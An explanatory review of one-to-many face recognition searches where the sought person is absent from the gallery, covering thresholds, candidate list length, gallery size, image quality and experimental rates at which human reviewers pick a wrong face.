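# Face searches in which the right person is absent: rare matches and the failure to reject every candidate

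## When a face search has no right answer

A one-to-many face search compares a photograph of one person with a large database of photographs of known people. Police forces run such searches to identify people seen on security cameras. Passport offices run them to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. Software compares the faces and, in many of these uses, produces a short list of the most similar ones. A person then decides whether any face on the list is the right one.

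The person sought in a face search may have no photograph in the database, but the software may still return a full list of people who look somewhat like them. The correct answer is then "none of these", but experiments have found that people often choose somebody anyway.

### From photograph to candidate list

The photograph of the person to be identified is the probe, and the database is the gallery. A search begins when the software converts the probe into a template, a set of numbers that summarises the features of the face. The gallery photographs also have templates. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software compares two templates numerically and produces a similarity score, which is generally higher for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people.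 Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while a one-to-many search takes, in effect, one for every photograph in the gallery.

The software then sorts the gallery by score. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report from the US standards institute that tests commercial algorithms, gives a made-up example in which Pat comes first with a score of 3.142, Bob second with 2.998 and Ben third with 1.602. The scores are on the algorithm's own scale, so 3.142 means only that Pat's photograph scored higher than the others, not that 3.142 is the probability that Pat is the person in the probe. Some photograph will come first even when the gallery doesn't include that person.

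The highest-ranked faces form the candidate list. Here, the target is the person shown in the probe, and a foil is any face on the list that belongs to someone else. A reviewer compares the probe with the candidates and gives an answer. According to NIST, the usual verdicts on a pair of photographs are that they show the same person, that they show different people, or that one is too poor to support a decision.

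Different people do this work in different settings. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied the Australian passport office, where facial reviewers with limited training checked about 60 candidate lists a day alongside their other checks on each application. They passed suspicious cases to a much smaller group of facial examiners, who have more training and compare faces in detail. In a criminal investigation, the chosen candidate becomes a lead for detectives. Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the candidate may also end up in a photo lineup shown to a witness.

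### Thresholds and fixed-length lists

Whoever sets up a search system must decide what it returns when nothing in the gallery looks much like the probe. One option is a threshold, a similarity score below which the system returns no candidate. With a high threshold, many searches return no candidates. At a border checkpoint that compares travellers with a watchlist, most searches should return no one, because most travellers are not on the list. An officer needs to look only when the system raises an alarm.

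Investigators mostly want to avoid losing the right face because it scored poorly. They may have a single bad picture and the time to look through some wrong faces. Many investigative systems therefore apply no threshold and return a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, whatever their scores. The FBI's photo system works this way. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), a review by the US homeland security and justice departments, explains that a police search of the system always returns between 2 and 50 photographs. The police agency chooses the number, and the default is 20. The FBI supplies the photographs as leads only and requires the officers who run searches to have training in reviewing them.

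A system of this kind always returns candidates. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, call a probe "out-of-gallery" when its subject has no photograph in the gallery, and they note that such a probe is still guaranteed a top-ranked match. With a list length of 20, the reviewer receives 20 faces in order of similarity, just as in a search for someone who is in the gallery. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of a fixed-length system at 100%, because every search for an unenrolled person returns somebody. That figure describes the software's output before review. Whether a wrong face on the list leads to a wrong identification depends on the reviewer.

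A stranger who comes top in a face search often scores lower than the right person would, but a poor or old photograph of the right person also scores low. NIST found that in at least 5% of images, the correct person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. Bhatta and colleagues likewise call it unreliable to judge from the score alone whether the top-ranked person is the target.

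Because of this overlap, a threshold that removes false candidates also removes some true ones. NIST tested algorithms on a gallery of 12 million people, with thresholds set so that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery would return any candidate. At that setting, the most accurate algorithm in the comparison failed to report 7.9% of the people who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in well under 1% of searches. The tests date from 2018 and the software has improved since, but a higher threshold still gives reviewers fewer false candidates and loses more true ones. Some agencies use a low threshold, which shortens the candidate list but doesn't often empty it.

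### Two reasons for a missing face

A candidate list is target-present if it contains a photograph of the target and target-absent if it does not. Target-absent lists arise in two different ways.

In an out-of-gallery search, the gallery contains no photograph of the target. NIST's examples are a person arrested for the first time and a person who has never held a visa or driving licence. Neither a better algorithm nor a longer candidate list can find these people. Nearly all real uses of face search allow for the target being absent. The exceptions are places such as a cruise ship, where the operator has enrolled every passenger and each search should find exactly one.

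The other cause is a ranking failure, in which the target is in the gallery but enough strangers score higher to push the right photograph off the list. A blurred or badly lit probe can cause this, as can a gap of years between the two photographs. A larger gallery also contains more strangers who might score well. Some gallery entries are nearly unmatchable because a clerk filed the picture sideways or the picture shows two people. A longer list does help with ranking failures. NIST found that reading down to the fiftieth candidate, instead of stopping at the first, cut the number of missed people by up to half.

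Ranking failures have become uncommon with good photographs. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory reports that the algorithm then in use on Britain's national police database returned the true match in over 99% of searches when the match was in the gallery. Failures are more common with poor photographs. Eight algorithms that NIST compared in 2018 failed to put the right person first in 0.3% to 1.1% of searches with police mugshots and 3.3% to 8.8% of searches with uncontrolled photographs from the internet. Those searches used different galleries, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of image quality. As software and photographs improve, a larger share of the remaining target-absent lists will come from searches for people who were never in the gallery.

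A reviewer cannot tell from the list whether the person is absent from the gallery or is in it but was not returned by the search. "None of these" is right in both cases, so it does not establish that the person is absent from the gallery, and a detective who later obtains a sharper picture has good reason to search again.

### The five possible outcomes

Suppose police search for a man caught on a shop camera, and the system returns eight faces, numbered 1 to 8. In one case, police arrested the man six years ago, and his custody photograph is face 3. The other seven faces are foils. In another, police have never arrested him, so his photograph is not in the gallery and all eight faces are foils. In both cases, the reviewer sees eight similar-looking men and may choose one or answer "none of these".

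| Candidate list | Reviewer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target-present (he is face 3) | Face 3 | Hit |
| Target-present (he is face 3) | Any of the other seven faces | Misidentification |
| Target-present (he is face 3) | "None of these" | Miss |
| Target-absent (he is not on the list) | "None of these" | Correct rejection |
| Target-absent (he is not on the list) | Any of the eight faces | False identification |

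Misidentification and false identification both attach the wrong name to a face, and an innocent person may suffer the same consequences from either. They still call for separate counts. When the target is on the list, a reviewer who is inclined to choose somebody has at least a chance of choosing correctly, while on a target-absent list every possible choice is wrong. A single accuracy score that averages over both kinds of list can hide this, because a reviewer who picks a face every time may collect a fair number of hits and never make a correct rejection. White and colleagues therefore analysed hits, misses, misidentifications and correct rejections separately. (They call a false identification a "false alarm", and its rate is simply whatever the correct rejections leave over.)

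### How often the right face is there

Target prevalence is the share of reviewed lists that contain the target. If a reviewer reviews 200 lists and the target appears on 4 of them, target prevalence is 2%.

A threshold can raise target prevalence among reviewed lists, because nobody reviews an empty result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery. A fixed-length system sends all 1,000 lists to reviewers, and if the ranking always puts the right person on the list when they are in the gallery, target prevalence is 2%. If a threshold blocks 900 of the 980 searches for absent people, along with 2 of the 20 for people in the gallery, reviewers get 98 lists. The target is on 18 of them, so prevalence is about 18% for the same set of searches.

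Prevalence is low in passport work because most applicants are honest. The search looks for an existing passport with the applicant's face under a different name, and an honest applicant has none. White and colleagues cite reports that about 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. If every fraud involved such a passport, a reviewer who checked 60 lists a day would meet a real duplicate about once in seven working days. Some frauds don't, so the true interval may well be longer. In their own experiments, the researchers put the target on half of the lists because they had limited time with the passport staff and needed enough lists of each kind to measure performance. They acknowledged that this differs from the job itself.

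A police search for an unknown suspect has no comparable base of honest customers. The suspect will be in the gallery if they have a custody photograph or, in some places, a driving licence, and the likelihood of this varies with the crime and the database. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the *Summary*, with a trained operator checking the results and an investigating officer reviewing any match. Nobody can tell from the results alone how many of the candidate lists contain the suspect, because the police do not know who the suspect is.

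Police forces can count how often a search yields a lead, but the rate varies widely and doesn't measure target prevalence. In Scotland, 98% of searches produced no potential lead, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner annual update* (2025). In Detroit, 60% of 115 requests brought a possible match in 2020, while one of nine searches led to something in 2025, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. A search without a lead may mean that the suspect was never in the gallery, but the software may also have ranked the suspect too low, or the reviewer may have overlooked the right face. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* links the Scottish result partly to inadequate custody images, which would mean that some searches missed people who were in the database. The lead rate can also overstate how often the right person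 is present, since a lead may point to the wrong person.

Face search also differs from checking identity documents in which event is rare. A guard who compares visitors with the photos on their passes sees the right person nearly every time, and only rarely someone carrying another person's card. In a face search where few targets are on the list, the rare event is a match. White and colleagues refer to a laboratory study of document checks in which one pair in ten was a mismatch and people became worse at noticing the mismatches. The same tendency to overlook rare events would lead a guard to accept an impostor but a face search reviewer to miss a true match, so results from one task cannot simply be applied to the other.

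### Three different claims about error

Statements about how often face searches "go wrong" can refer to three quantities. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might pick someone from 10 of every 100 lists that don't include the right person.

The *error rate per target-absent list* is then 10%. It measures how often this reviewer errs when the right person is absent from the list, but not how often such lists occur.

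The *number of errors in a caseload* also depends on volume. At the same error rate, the reviewer makes about 100 false identifications over 1,000 target-absent lists and about 1,000 over 10,000. Misidentifications from target-present lists add to the total.

The *share of picks that are wrong* also depends on the number of correct picks. If the reviewer made 100 wrong picks and 900 correct ones, one pick in ten is wrong. If few targets were on the lists and the reviewer made only 10 correct picks, the same 100 errors make up ten picks in every eleven. A detective who has just received a name needs to know this share. An experiment like that of White and colleagues, which put the target on half of the lists, measures the error rate per list instead.

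## How often people pick someone when the right person is absent

In most experiments, participants made false identifications on between a fifth and a half of the target-absent lists. Nobody in ordinary casework knows when the target is absent, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers built the lists and left the target out of some of them.

### Arrays of ten faces

The early experiments did not use face recognition software. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999) showed people a young man's face from a high-quality video and photographs of ten young men. He was among the ten in half of the arrays, and participants had to pick him out or answer that he was absent. The researchers used different cameras for the video and the photographs but took both on the same day, so the men had not aged in between.

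Megreya and Burton's *Matching Faces to Photographs* (2008) reports that participants in that study made errors on roughly 30% of the arrays, whether or not the target was there. When the target was absent, every error was a false identification, so participants picked the wrong person about three times in ten. Bruce and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when the pose and expression differed between the pictures. In another of their experiments, every array contained the target and participants still made many errors, so unfamiliar faces are hard to compare even when nobody has to decide whether to reject the whole array.

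Megreya and Burton tested whether people do better with a real person in front of them than with a photograph. In their study, 36 young Egyptian men took turns standing beside a screen showing ten photographs. Fifty students compared each man with the photographs for as long as they liked, and another fifty did the same with a still picture of each man. The researchers told everyone that the target would appear in only half of the arrays.

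On average, students wrongly picked someone from 6.8 of the 18 arrays that did not include the target, or 38%. The rate was the same for live men and for pictures. When the target was present, they picked him a little over 70% of the time. The photographs of the men were at most eight months old, so a passport officer would rarely have such favourable conditions.

Students varied widely around the average. Among those who saw the men live, false identification rates ranged from 5% to 72%, so two people doing the same job with the same lists could make very different numbers of false identifications.

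In another experiment with the same arrays, students saw each target for 30 seconds and then, after a five-second gap, tried to find him from memory. They made false identifications on only about 20% of the target-absent arrays, but they also found the target less often, about 61% of the time. They missed him on 28% of the arrays that included him, compared with 11% to 13% for students who could still see him. With the face in view, students chose somebody more often, and some of the extra choices were wrong. The experiments used different students, so the comparison is loose, but students clearly still chose strangers when they could compare the faces side by side.

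### Lists drawn from a million passports

In the ten-face experiments, the researchers picked the foils from small collections. Megreya and Burton, for example, had photographs of 230 volunteers. Face search software can look for similar faces among millions of people, and White and colleagues tested how reviewers handle the results.

Their first experiment began with 1,224 passport applicants. For each one, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. Those eight faces formed the target-absent list. To make a target-present list, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with the photograph from the applicant's previous passport. The earlier photograph was 9.7 years older on average for adults and a little over six years older for children and adolescents. The researchers shuffled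 each list so that a face's position did not show how highly the software had ranked it.

Thirty-six students each judged 300 lists, half of which did not include the right person. They answered correctly on 45.1% of lists for adult applicants, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. A student who always answered "none of these" would have scored 50% but missed every duplicate passport.

With equal numbers of the two kinds of list, a score below 50% means that false identifications outnumbered hits. For adult faces, the false identification rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the hit rate, so students picked somebody from a list without the applicant more often than they picked the applicant from a list that included them.

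White and colleagues describe the error rates on target-absent and target-present lists as comparable, so students made false identifications on roughly half of the target-absent lists. In *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, White (2018) tells general readers that the average person errs on one candidate list in two and chooses the wrong person 40% of the time. The 40% seems to cover both kinds of list, and so to combine misidentifications with false identifications. If so, about four errors in five were wrong picks and one in five was a miss.

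The long gap between passport photographs made targets harder to find, but it cannot explain the errors on target-absent lists, which contained no old photograph of the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that the foils caused these errors, because software searching a million photographs finds closer lookalikes than a researcher can in a small collection. The applicants' ages also mattered mostly on target-present lists, where students found fewer children than adults. On target-absent lists the differences were small, though students picked wrong faces somewhat more often for adolescents than for children or adults.

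### Review staff and examiners

The second experiment compared people who did this work for a living (24 facial reviewers from the Australian passport office and seven facial examiners) with 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each person had at most 18 seconds to judge each of 180 lists, half of which did not include the right person.

The reviewers gave the right answer on 48.1% of lists and the untrained participants on 47.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups made slightly more false identifications than hits. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and those who had worked there longer were no more accurate. Checking dozens of lists a day had evidently not taught them to reject wrong faces, and in ordinary work a reviewer who wrongly clears a list may never find out.

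The examiners scored 69.1%. Their error rate on target-absent lists was 25 percentage points lower than that of the other groups. If the others made false identifications on about half of those lists, the examiners did so on about a quarter. When the target was present, the examiners' hit rate was 18 percentage points higher and their misidentification rate was 20 points lower.

However, the examiners missed about as many targets as everyone else. A reviewer can avoid wrong picks by answering "none of these" more often, but will then miss more targets. The examiners avoided wrong picks without missing more targets, and a separate measure of how readily each group chose somebody also showed no significant difference. The examiners seem to have been better at seeing that two similar faces belonged to different people, and White and colleagues raise the possibility that the examiners' expertise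 is tuned to such differences.

The result is encouraging, but it rests on seven people from one office. On target-absent lists, the examiners' advantage over the reviewers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), but their advantage over the untrained group was. The experiment also cannot show what caused the advantage. Examiners receive more training, discuss cases with colleagues and get feedback, but people who are naturally good with faces may also be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. Accuracy among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so natural ability could explain much of the advantage.

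The 18-second limit probably matters most for examiners, because their normal work involves long, detailed comparisons. Earlier research found that their advantage over untrained people is clearest when they have more time. The limit is a less convincing explanation for the other groups' poor scores, because students in the first experiment did no better with no limit on individual lists. They took about ten seconds per list on average.

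The rate of "one list in two" may also depend on the software. White and colleagues used a commercial algorithm from before deep learning transformed face recognition, and a newer algorithm may fill a list with different lookalikes. The composition of the gallery may matter too. In an unplanned comparison, participants were more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), largely because they made fewer wrong picks. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, and the researchers suggest as a possible explanation that the gallery therefore contained more close lookalikes for Caucasian applicants.

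Measured rates also depend on how an experiment counts unsure answers. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, used a later version of the passport task with four candidates. Participants rated each candidate separately, from certain non-match to certain match, and could revise their ratings at the end. The researchers counted "unsure" as a match when calculating hits and false alarms, so a participant who rejected three foils and was unsure about the fourth had made a false identification. A passport office that sends doubtful cases to an examiner might reasonably use the same rule, but a doubtful referral does less harm than a confident wrong name.

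### Fifty faces, with and without scores

Real search systems often return more than eight faces. The Italian police system, SARI, searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a percentage showing its similarity to the probe. Officers can view the candidates four or eight at a time, and their superiors sometimes tell them to ignore the percentages. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory version of the system to test whether the layout and the percentages affect people's choices.

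The experiment had 180 untrained participants in nine groups of 20. Each participant studied a target's face for five seconds and then had up to three and a half minutes to search a list of 50 faces. Each did this ten times, and the target was absent from five of the lists. Participants could click on any candidate to see it next to the target. Some groups saw several faces in a grid, some saw four faces in a column, and some saw one face at a time. Within each layout, one group saw no percentages, one saw them with an explanation, and one saw them with an instruction to disregard them.

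The table gives the share of target-absent lists from which each group picked a face.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages shown | Percentages shown, with instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four in a column | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Averaged over the three columns, participants made false identifications on 28% of target-absent lists with the grid, 41% with the column and 40% with single faces. The difference between the grid and the column was statistically significant, while the difference between the grid and single faces narrowly missed significance. Participants found the target about equally often in all three layouts, so there was no sign that the grid reduced hits along with false identifications. Naser and colleagues therefore recommend the grid.

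The case for the grid is less clear when the groups are compared separately. Without percentages, people who saw one face at a time made the fewest false identifications, at 24%. With that layout, the rate was much higher in the groups that saw percentages, and highest in the group told to ignore them. But percentages had no significant effect overall, and the apparent link between percentages and layout was not significant either (p = 0.08). With only 20 people in each group and five target-absent lists per person, differences of this size can arise by chance. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that telling people to ignore the scores does not help, but establishing this would take a larger study.

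The results also do not show how Italian police officers perform, because the participants had no training and had to remember the target's face except when they clicked for a direct comparison. The researchers assembled all ten lists from 500 faces, many of them computer-generated. A search of 10 million real photographs would probably find closer lookalikes, which could raise the false identification rate.

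People can pick an innocent person even from a very short list. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates, all of them innocent. In one task, 74% of participants identified one of the three, and in another, 57% did. The researchers had attached random information to the candidates, such as a similarity rating or a criminal past, which may have encouraged people to choose. Because the right person was never on a list, the experiments did not measure how well participants would have recognised him.

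### Why the length of the list matters

Every extra foil gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. A simple model shows how quickly these chances could add up. Suppose a reviewer has the same probability, *p*, of accepting each foil, and that the decision on one face has no effect on the decision on the next. The probability of rejecting one foil is 1 − *p*, and the probability of rejecting all *n* foils on a target-absent list is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of accepting at least one is therefore:

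1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of accepting any one foil, is 8% and the list has eight foils, the reviewer rejects them all with probability 0.92⁸, or about 51%. The reviewer therefore makes at least one false identification on about 49% of target-absent lists, despite rejecting 92% of the wrong faces.

| Foils on the list | False identifications if *p* is 2% | False identifications if *p* is 8% |
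|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 8 | 15% | 49% |
| 20 | 33% | 81% |
| 50 | 64% | 98% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

In experiments, people have picked someone from target-absent arrays less often than the formula predicts. Megreya and Burton ran a further experiment in which students compared each man with one photograph instead of ten. The students accepted the wrong photograph 16% of the time when they saw the man in a picture and 23% of the time when they saw him live. From those rates, the formula predicts false identifications on about 82% and 93% of ten-face arrays, but the actual figure was 38% in both cases. An earlier study by the same two researchers found an even wider gap, according to figures cited by Naser and colleagues. Participants wrongly accepted 22% of single photographs, from which the formula predicts that they would pick someone from about 92% of target-absent arrays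 of ten. They did so on 23%.

The model exaggerates the effect of list length because both of its assumptions are wrong. An agency therefore cannot test its staff on pairs of photographs and calculate from the results how they will do with candidate lists.

A search returns faces in order of similarity, so a reviewer will usually be less likely to accept the twentieth candidate than the first. It is therefore a mistake to give every foil the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting the top face, and that the chance halves with each face after it. The first four faces would produce a false identification on 33% of target-absent lists, and extending the list to 100 faces would raise this only to 35%. The chance of acceptance may fall more slowly on real lists, because in a gallery of many millions the twentieth face may look almost as much like the target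 as the first.

Decisions about different faces are also linked, because the same reviewer makes all of them. Imagine that half of an agency's reviewers never accept a foil and the other half accept each one 16% of the time. The average is still 8%, but false identifications occur on 38% of eight-face lists instead of 49%, because some of the careless reviewers' mistakes fall on the same list. Real reviewers differ less than this, but their differences persist. Balsdon and colleagues tested 114 students twice, a week apart and with different faces, and found a correlation of 0.60 between their two scores. Errors also cluster around certain targets. In Megreya and Burton's ten-face experiment, the men who led to more false identifications when students saw them live also tended to lead to more when students saw them in pictures (a correlation of 0.46).

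Reviewers can also compare the candidates with one another. Seeing ten lookalikes may make a reviewer realise that many strangers look like the target, so that no single resemblance seems as striking as it would alone. But a row of faces can also lead a reviewer to pick the closest match even if it is not good enough. The difference between the single-photograph and ten-face results does not show how much either tendency contributed.

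The best evidence on how the length of a candidate list affects reviewers comes from *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018), which varied the length in two experiments, one with inexperienced reviewers and one with experienced reviewers. Lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer hits than shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer and felt less confident. The pattern was the same in both groups.

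Hits fell while false alarms rose, so the long lists made the right face harder to find and the wrong ones harder to reject. If they had only made people more willing to choose, hits would not have fallen. The reviewers' response times suggest an explanation: correct answers tended to come quickly, and when a search failed, reviewers fell back on guesses that were often wrong. A search for the target always fails on a target-absent list, so a habit of guessing would cause the most errors there.

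When NIST found a benefit in longer lists, it was counting whether the right photograph appeared on the list, not whether anyone recognised it. The results of Heyer and colleagues suggest that reviewers will overlook some of the targets that a longer list adds, and will pick more strangers when the target is absent.

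## Why the wrong faces look right

A target-absent list contains the strangers in the gallery whose photographs the software rates as most similar to the probe. Telling them apart from the target is harder than telling apart two people chosen at random. How much harder depends on the size of the gallery, the quality of the probe and the ranking algorithm.

### Larger galleries and closer look-alikes

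Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) compared scores for all pairs of strangers in a large set of police photographs with the score of the top-ranked stranger for each probe in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*. The top-ranked strangers scored higher as a group because each had the best score out of thousands. Similarly, the tallest of 1,000 men is usually taller than the tallest of ten, even if both groups have the same average height.

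Each person added to a gallery increases the chance that it contains someone who closely resembles the target. The target's own score does not change, because it depends only on the two photographs of the target. Argueta and colleagues report that *Analyzing the impact of demographic and operational variables on 1-to-many face ID search*, by Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2024), found higher scores for strangers in larger galleries, while scores for true matches stayed much the same. A larger gallery therefore narrows the target's lead over the closest stranger, and makes that stranger a more convincing match when the target is absent.

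While preparing an experiment on witness lineups, Argueta and colleagues measured how similar the best-scoring stranger was to the probe in galleries of three sizes. They searched for men using ArcFace, a widely available recognition model, and scored similarity on a scale where two identical templates score 1. The average similarity was 0.181 with 500 photographs, 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with about 24,000.

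These averages come from at most eight targets per gallery, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant. Similarity rose more between 5,000 and 24,000 photographs than between 500 and 5,000, even though the gallery grew by a smaller factor. The researchers took the largest gallery from a later version of the photograph collection, which may have contributed to the jump. The direction of the change fits the other evidence, but the exact figures are a poor basis for predicting what happens with millions of photographs.

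The number of photographs in a gallery matters less than the number of people in it who could resemble the target. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

### The chance that a stranger passes a threshold

For a system with a threshold, a simple model shows how quickly a growing gallery produces false candidates. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets it out. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that two photographs of different people score above the threshold. In an out-of-gallery search, each of the *N* people in the gallery stays below the threshold with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all of them stay below it with probability (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the chance that the search returns at least one stranger is:

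1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

The average number of strangers above the threshold is *N* × *f*. The table shows both quantities when *f* is one in a million.

| People in the gallery | Chance that an out-of-gallery search returns someone | Average number of strangers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 10 |

An error rate that seems negligible for a single comparison can therefore produce a false candidate in most searches for people who aren't in the gallery, so an operator with a large gallery needs a far stricter threshold. NIST's 2019 tests on 12 million people used thresholds that let only one such search in a thousand return a candidate. Under the model, that requires a false match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons.

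For systems that apply no threshold, the model helps estimate how closely the top-ranked stranger is likely to resemble the person searched for. In a gallery of a million people, there is a 63% chance that the top-ranked stranger would pass a threshold that only one random pair in a million would pass. The reviewer then has to reject a resemblance that is common at the top of a search, though it would be extraordinary between two people who met by chance.

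NIST warns that the model applies only to software that searches by making *N* separate comparisons, sorting the scores and returning those above a threshold. Most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not. Some of the others adjust the highest scores between strangers so that the rate of false candidates stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. For these algorithms, an agency has to measure the rate by running searches. The adjustment controls how many strangers pass the threshold, but a larger gallery still contains more people who might resemble the target.

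Using a single value of *f* is also a simplification, because two people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry tend to get higher match scores. Suppose a gallery of one million contains 900,000 people from one group and 100,000 from another. Let *f* be one in a million for two people from the same group and one in 100 million for two people from different groups. An out-of-gallery search then returns someone about 59% of the time for a target from the larger group, but only about 10% of the time for a target from the smaller one.

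Measured false match rates also differ between groups. Bhatta and colleagues found that, at a single threshold, the rate was lowest among white men and highest among Black women. A group can therefore account for many false candidates because it makes up much of the gallery, because its members score higher against one another, or both. The total also depends on how many searches are for members of that group.

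### Blurred and low-resolution probes

Larger galleries raise the scores of the top-ranked strangers, while poor probe images lower the scores of true matches. Bhatta and colleagues blurred their probes in five steps and, in a separate test, reduced them from 224 × 224 pixels to as little as 28 × 28. They left the gallery photographs sharp, much like a police search that compares a security camera image with custody photographs. With all three algorithms they tested, scores for true matches fell as the probes got worse, but scores for the top-ranked strangers hardly changed.

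The researchers then counted how often a stranger outscored the target. This happened in more than 1% of searches for women with ArcFace and the strongest blur, and in more than 10% with the smallest images. The target was in the gallery in all of these searches, so the errors were ranking failures. Sunglasses in the probe image also make searches less accurate, according to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024).

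The same shift matters when the target was never in the gallery, because a low top score is weaker evidence of the target's absence if the probe is blurred.

Poor images also lack the details that people need to reject a stranger. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 participants to compare sharp photographs with low-resolution ones, which had 5 to 30 pixels between the centres of the eyes. A US forensic standards group has reported that recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels.

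At 10 pixels, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet their average confidence was 77%. At 5 pixels, accuracy fell to 35.9%, but confidence fell only to 70.7%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, so these figures do not apply to every poor photograph, but they suggest that untrained people may fail to notice when an image contains too little information for a decision.

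Training seems to help people recognise when an image lacks detail, though it cannot restore that detail. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance images. The experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% with the best images to 45–54% with the worst, but they also became less certain of their conclusions. Merino and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants said they could not see the inner features clearly in the worst images and relied mainly on outer ones. Strangers can easily share outer features such as a hairline or face shape.

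In the Detroit theft investigation that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the Michigan State Police searched a gallery of about 49 million photographs using a surveillance image whose quality they had assessed as "poor". Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. One ranked an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ninth but did not return his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery. The other returned neither photograph. A reviewer who saw only the expired licence photograph would have had no reason to suspect that the resemblance depended so heavily on the choice of photograph and algorithm.

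### Better algorithms and harder lists

A more accurate algorithm can make the reviewer's job harder. In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (Clothier, Michalski and colleagues, 2024), forty novices judged 120 lists of eight faces that came from an older and a newer algorithm by the same company. Argueta and colleagues report that, with the newer algorithm's lists, participants picked the target less often when the target was present and rejected the whole list less often when the target was absent.

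A plausible explanation is that the newer algorithm was better at finding similar faces, including those of strangers. An older algorithm is more affected by lighting, pose and expression, so it may rank highly someone a person would dismiss at a glance. A better algorithm replaces some of these candidates with people who do look like the target. If so, the error rates that White and colleagues measured with an algorithm from before deep learning may be too low for lists from current software. But the Clothier experiment tested only novices, so it cannot show how much harder the new lists would be for trained examiners.

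Even if reviewers make worse decisions on each list, the complete search also may not find fewer people, because a better algorithm lists the target more often. Suppose an old algorithm lists the target in 90% of searches for people in the gallery, and reviewers pick the target from half of the lists that include it. The complete search then finds 45% of these people. If a new algorithm lists the target in 99% of searches and reviewers pick the target from 47% of those lists, the complete search finds about 46.5%.

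When the right person is not in the gallery, a better ranking only gives the reviewer closer look-alikes, which are harder to reject. A more accurate algorithm can still help if the agency uses a threshold, because it separates true matches from strangers more cleanly. The threshold can then remove more false candidates without losing more true ones.

### Testing reviewers on the software's own mistakes

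Edakoth and colleagues examined the problem more directly by testing people on pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They first used four algorithms of comparable accuracy to score the similarity of good-quality photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that would produce one false match per 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million comparisons of different people.

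These four thresholds defined three intervals. The lowest contained pairs that would pass at a threshold of one in 1,000 but fail at one in 10,000. The highest contained pairs that would pass at one in 100,000 but fail at one in a million. From each interval, the researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of different people, with one substitution to avoid using the same person twice. They removed twins from the data.

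The 801 volunteers had no training in face comparison and did the test on tablets without a time limit. Each judged 12 pairs of faces that one algorithm had matched, nine of different people and three of the same person. They answered on a seven-point scale from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The volunteers did not see the algorithm's scores or learn that it had matched the pairs.

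Participants wrongly accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the lowest interval and 21% in the highest. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, or d', which measures how well people tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, regardless of any bias towards one answer. It is the distance between the rates of correct and false acceptances after both are converted to positions on a standard bell curve. A person who accepts both kinds of pair equally often has a d' of 0.

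| Interval (false match rate) | False acceptances | d' |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| One in 10,000 to one in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| One in 100,000 to one in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

(The middle rate of false acceptances can be calculated from the published d' and the accompanying measure of the volunteers' response bias.) Most of the decline occurred between the middle and highest intervals. The difference in d' between the two lower intervals was small enough to be due to chance.

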